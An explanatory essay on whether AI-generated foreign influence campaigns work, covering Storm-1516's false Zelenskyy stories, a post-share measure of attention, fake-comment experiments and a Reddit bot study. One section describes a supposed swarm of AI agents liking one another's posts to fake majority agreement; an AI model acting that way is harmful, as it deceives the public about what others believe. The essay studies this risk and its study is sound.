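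Language models make posts easier to write, but that doesn't make people read or believe them. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question. The fake research institute that Russian operators built with ChatGPT supports both points, since it looked credible but its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

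A campaign may also aim for something other than persuasion. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studied 11 false stories that the Russian operation Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Most accused him or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Linvill argues that the operation aimed to change what people talked about, which could mislead policymakers about what the public believes.

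Warren and Linvill measured this with post counts. For each story they chose a word that people had hardly ever used in posts about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", and calculated

$$\text{story's share} = \frac{\text{posts with "Zelenskyy" and the story's word}}{\text{all posts with "Zelenskyy"}}$$

The stories' share of all posts on X about Zelenskyy was close to zero in the weeks before a story appeared and averaged about 8 per cent in the week afterwards. Using a share also deals with one fault of raw volume, because a busy news week for Zelenskyy would add to the total without adding posts about yachts.

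Like other counts, the 8 per cent measures attention rather than belief, because a post that debunked the Cartier story would contain the same two words as one that repeated it. The method also depended on knowing which stories were Russian inventions. An investigator without that knowledge could look for words that suddenly appear beside a politician's name, but a real scandal would produce them too.

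### When a false majority changes what people think others believe

False popularity might persuade people even if no single post does. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI agents could spread the same view through many communities and like one another's posts, creating an "illusion of majority agreement". They expect people to adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. People who mistake one operator's accounts for many independent voices would also give the apparent consensus too much weight. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a risk that depends on platform design, and they did not test it.

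In experiments reported in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl (2021) found that only a few fake comments posing as ordinary citizens' could bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the direction the comments favoured. They also tested three ways of preparing readers to resist this effect, but only one worked, and its protection did not last.

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed pro-Russian comments of this kind to 2,353 people and reported persuasive effects on readers' opinions (*The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*).

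These experiments make it plausible that false popularity works, but as in the experiments on AI conversations, the researchers put the material in front of the participants. In ordinary use, many people would never see the comments. People who believe that most others support a candidate also won't necessarily vote for that candidate, and the belief might even lead a supporter to stay at home.

An experiment on Reddit suggests that a simple sign of approval does little to change behaviour. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used an account that looked human or one that was openly a bot to give awards to users' posts. They compared these users with others who received no award, for a total of 2,442 people. The awards did not make people post more, and one type of award from the bot made them post less. This evidence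 is only indirect, because an award for one's own post differs from an apparent majority on a political question, and the researchers avoided political forums.

If a few comments can create a false majority, a campaign doesn't need a large count. Five friendly comments under a local news story could make a candidate look popular to readers, but they would add only five posts to the count, or none if they appeared on a newspaper's own website.

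A campaign can also have an effect by being discovered. Eady and colleagues point out that foreign interference may succeed by provoking a reaction at home, even if the posts persuade nobody. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. Romania's court annulled an election over covert promotion without establishing how many votes the promotion had won. A false accusation could cause similar distrust, so an investigator who announces a campaign based on an unusual count could do some of the damage of a real one.
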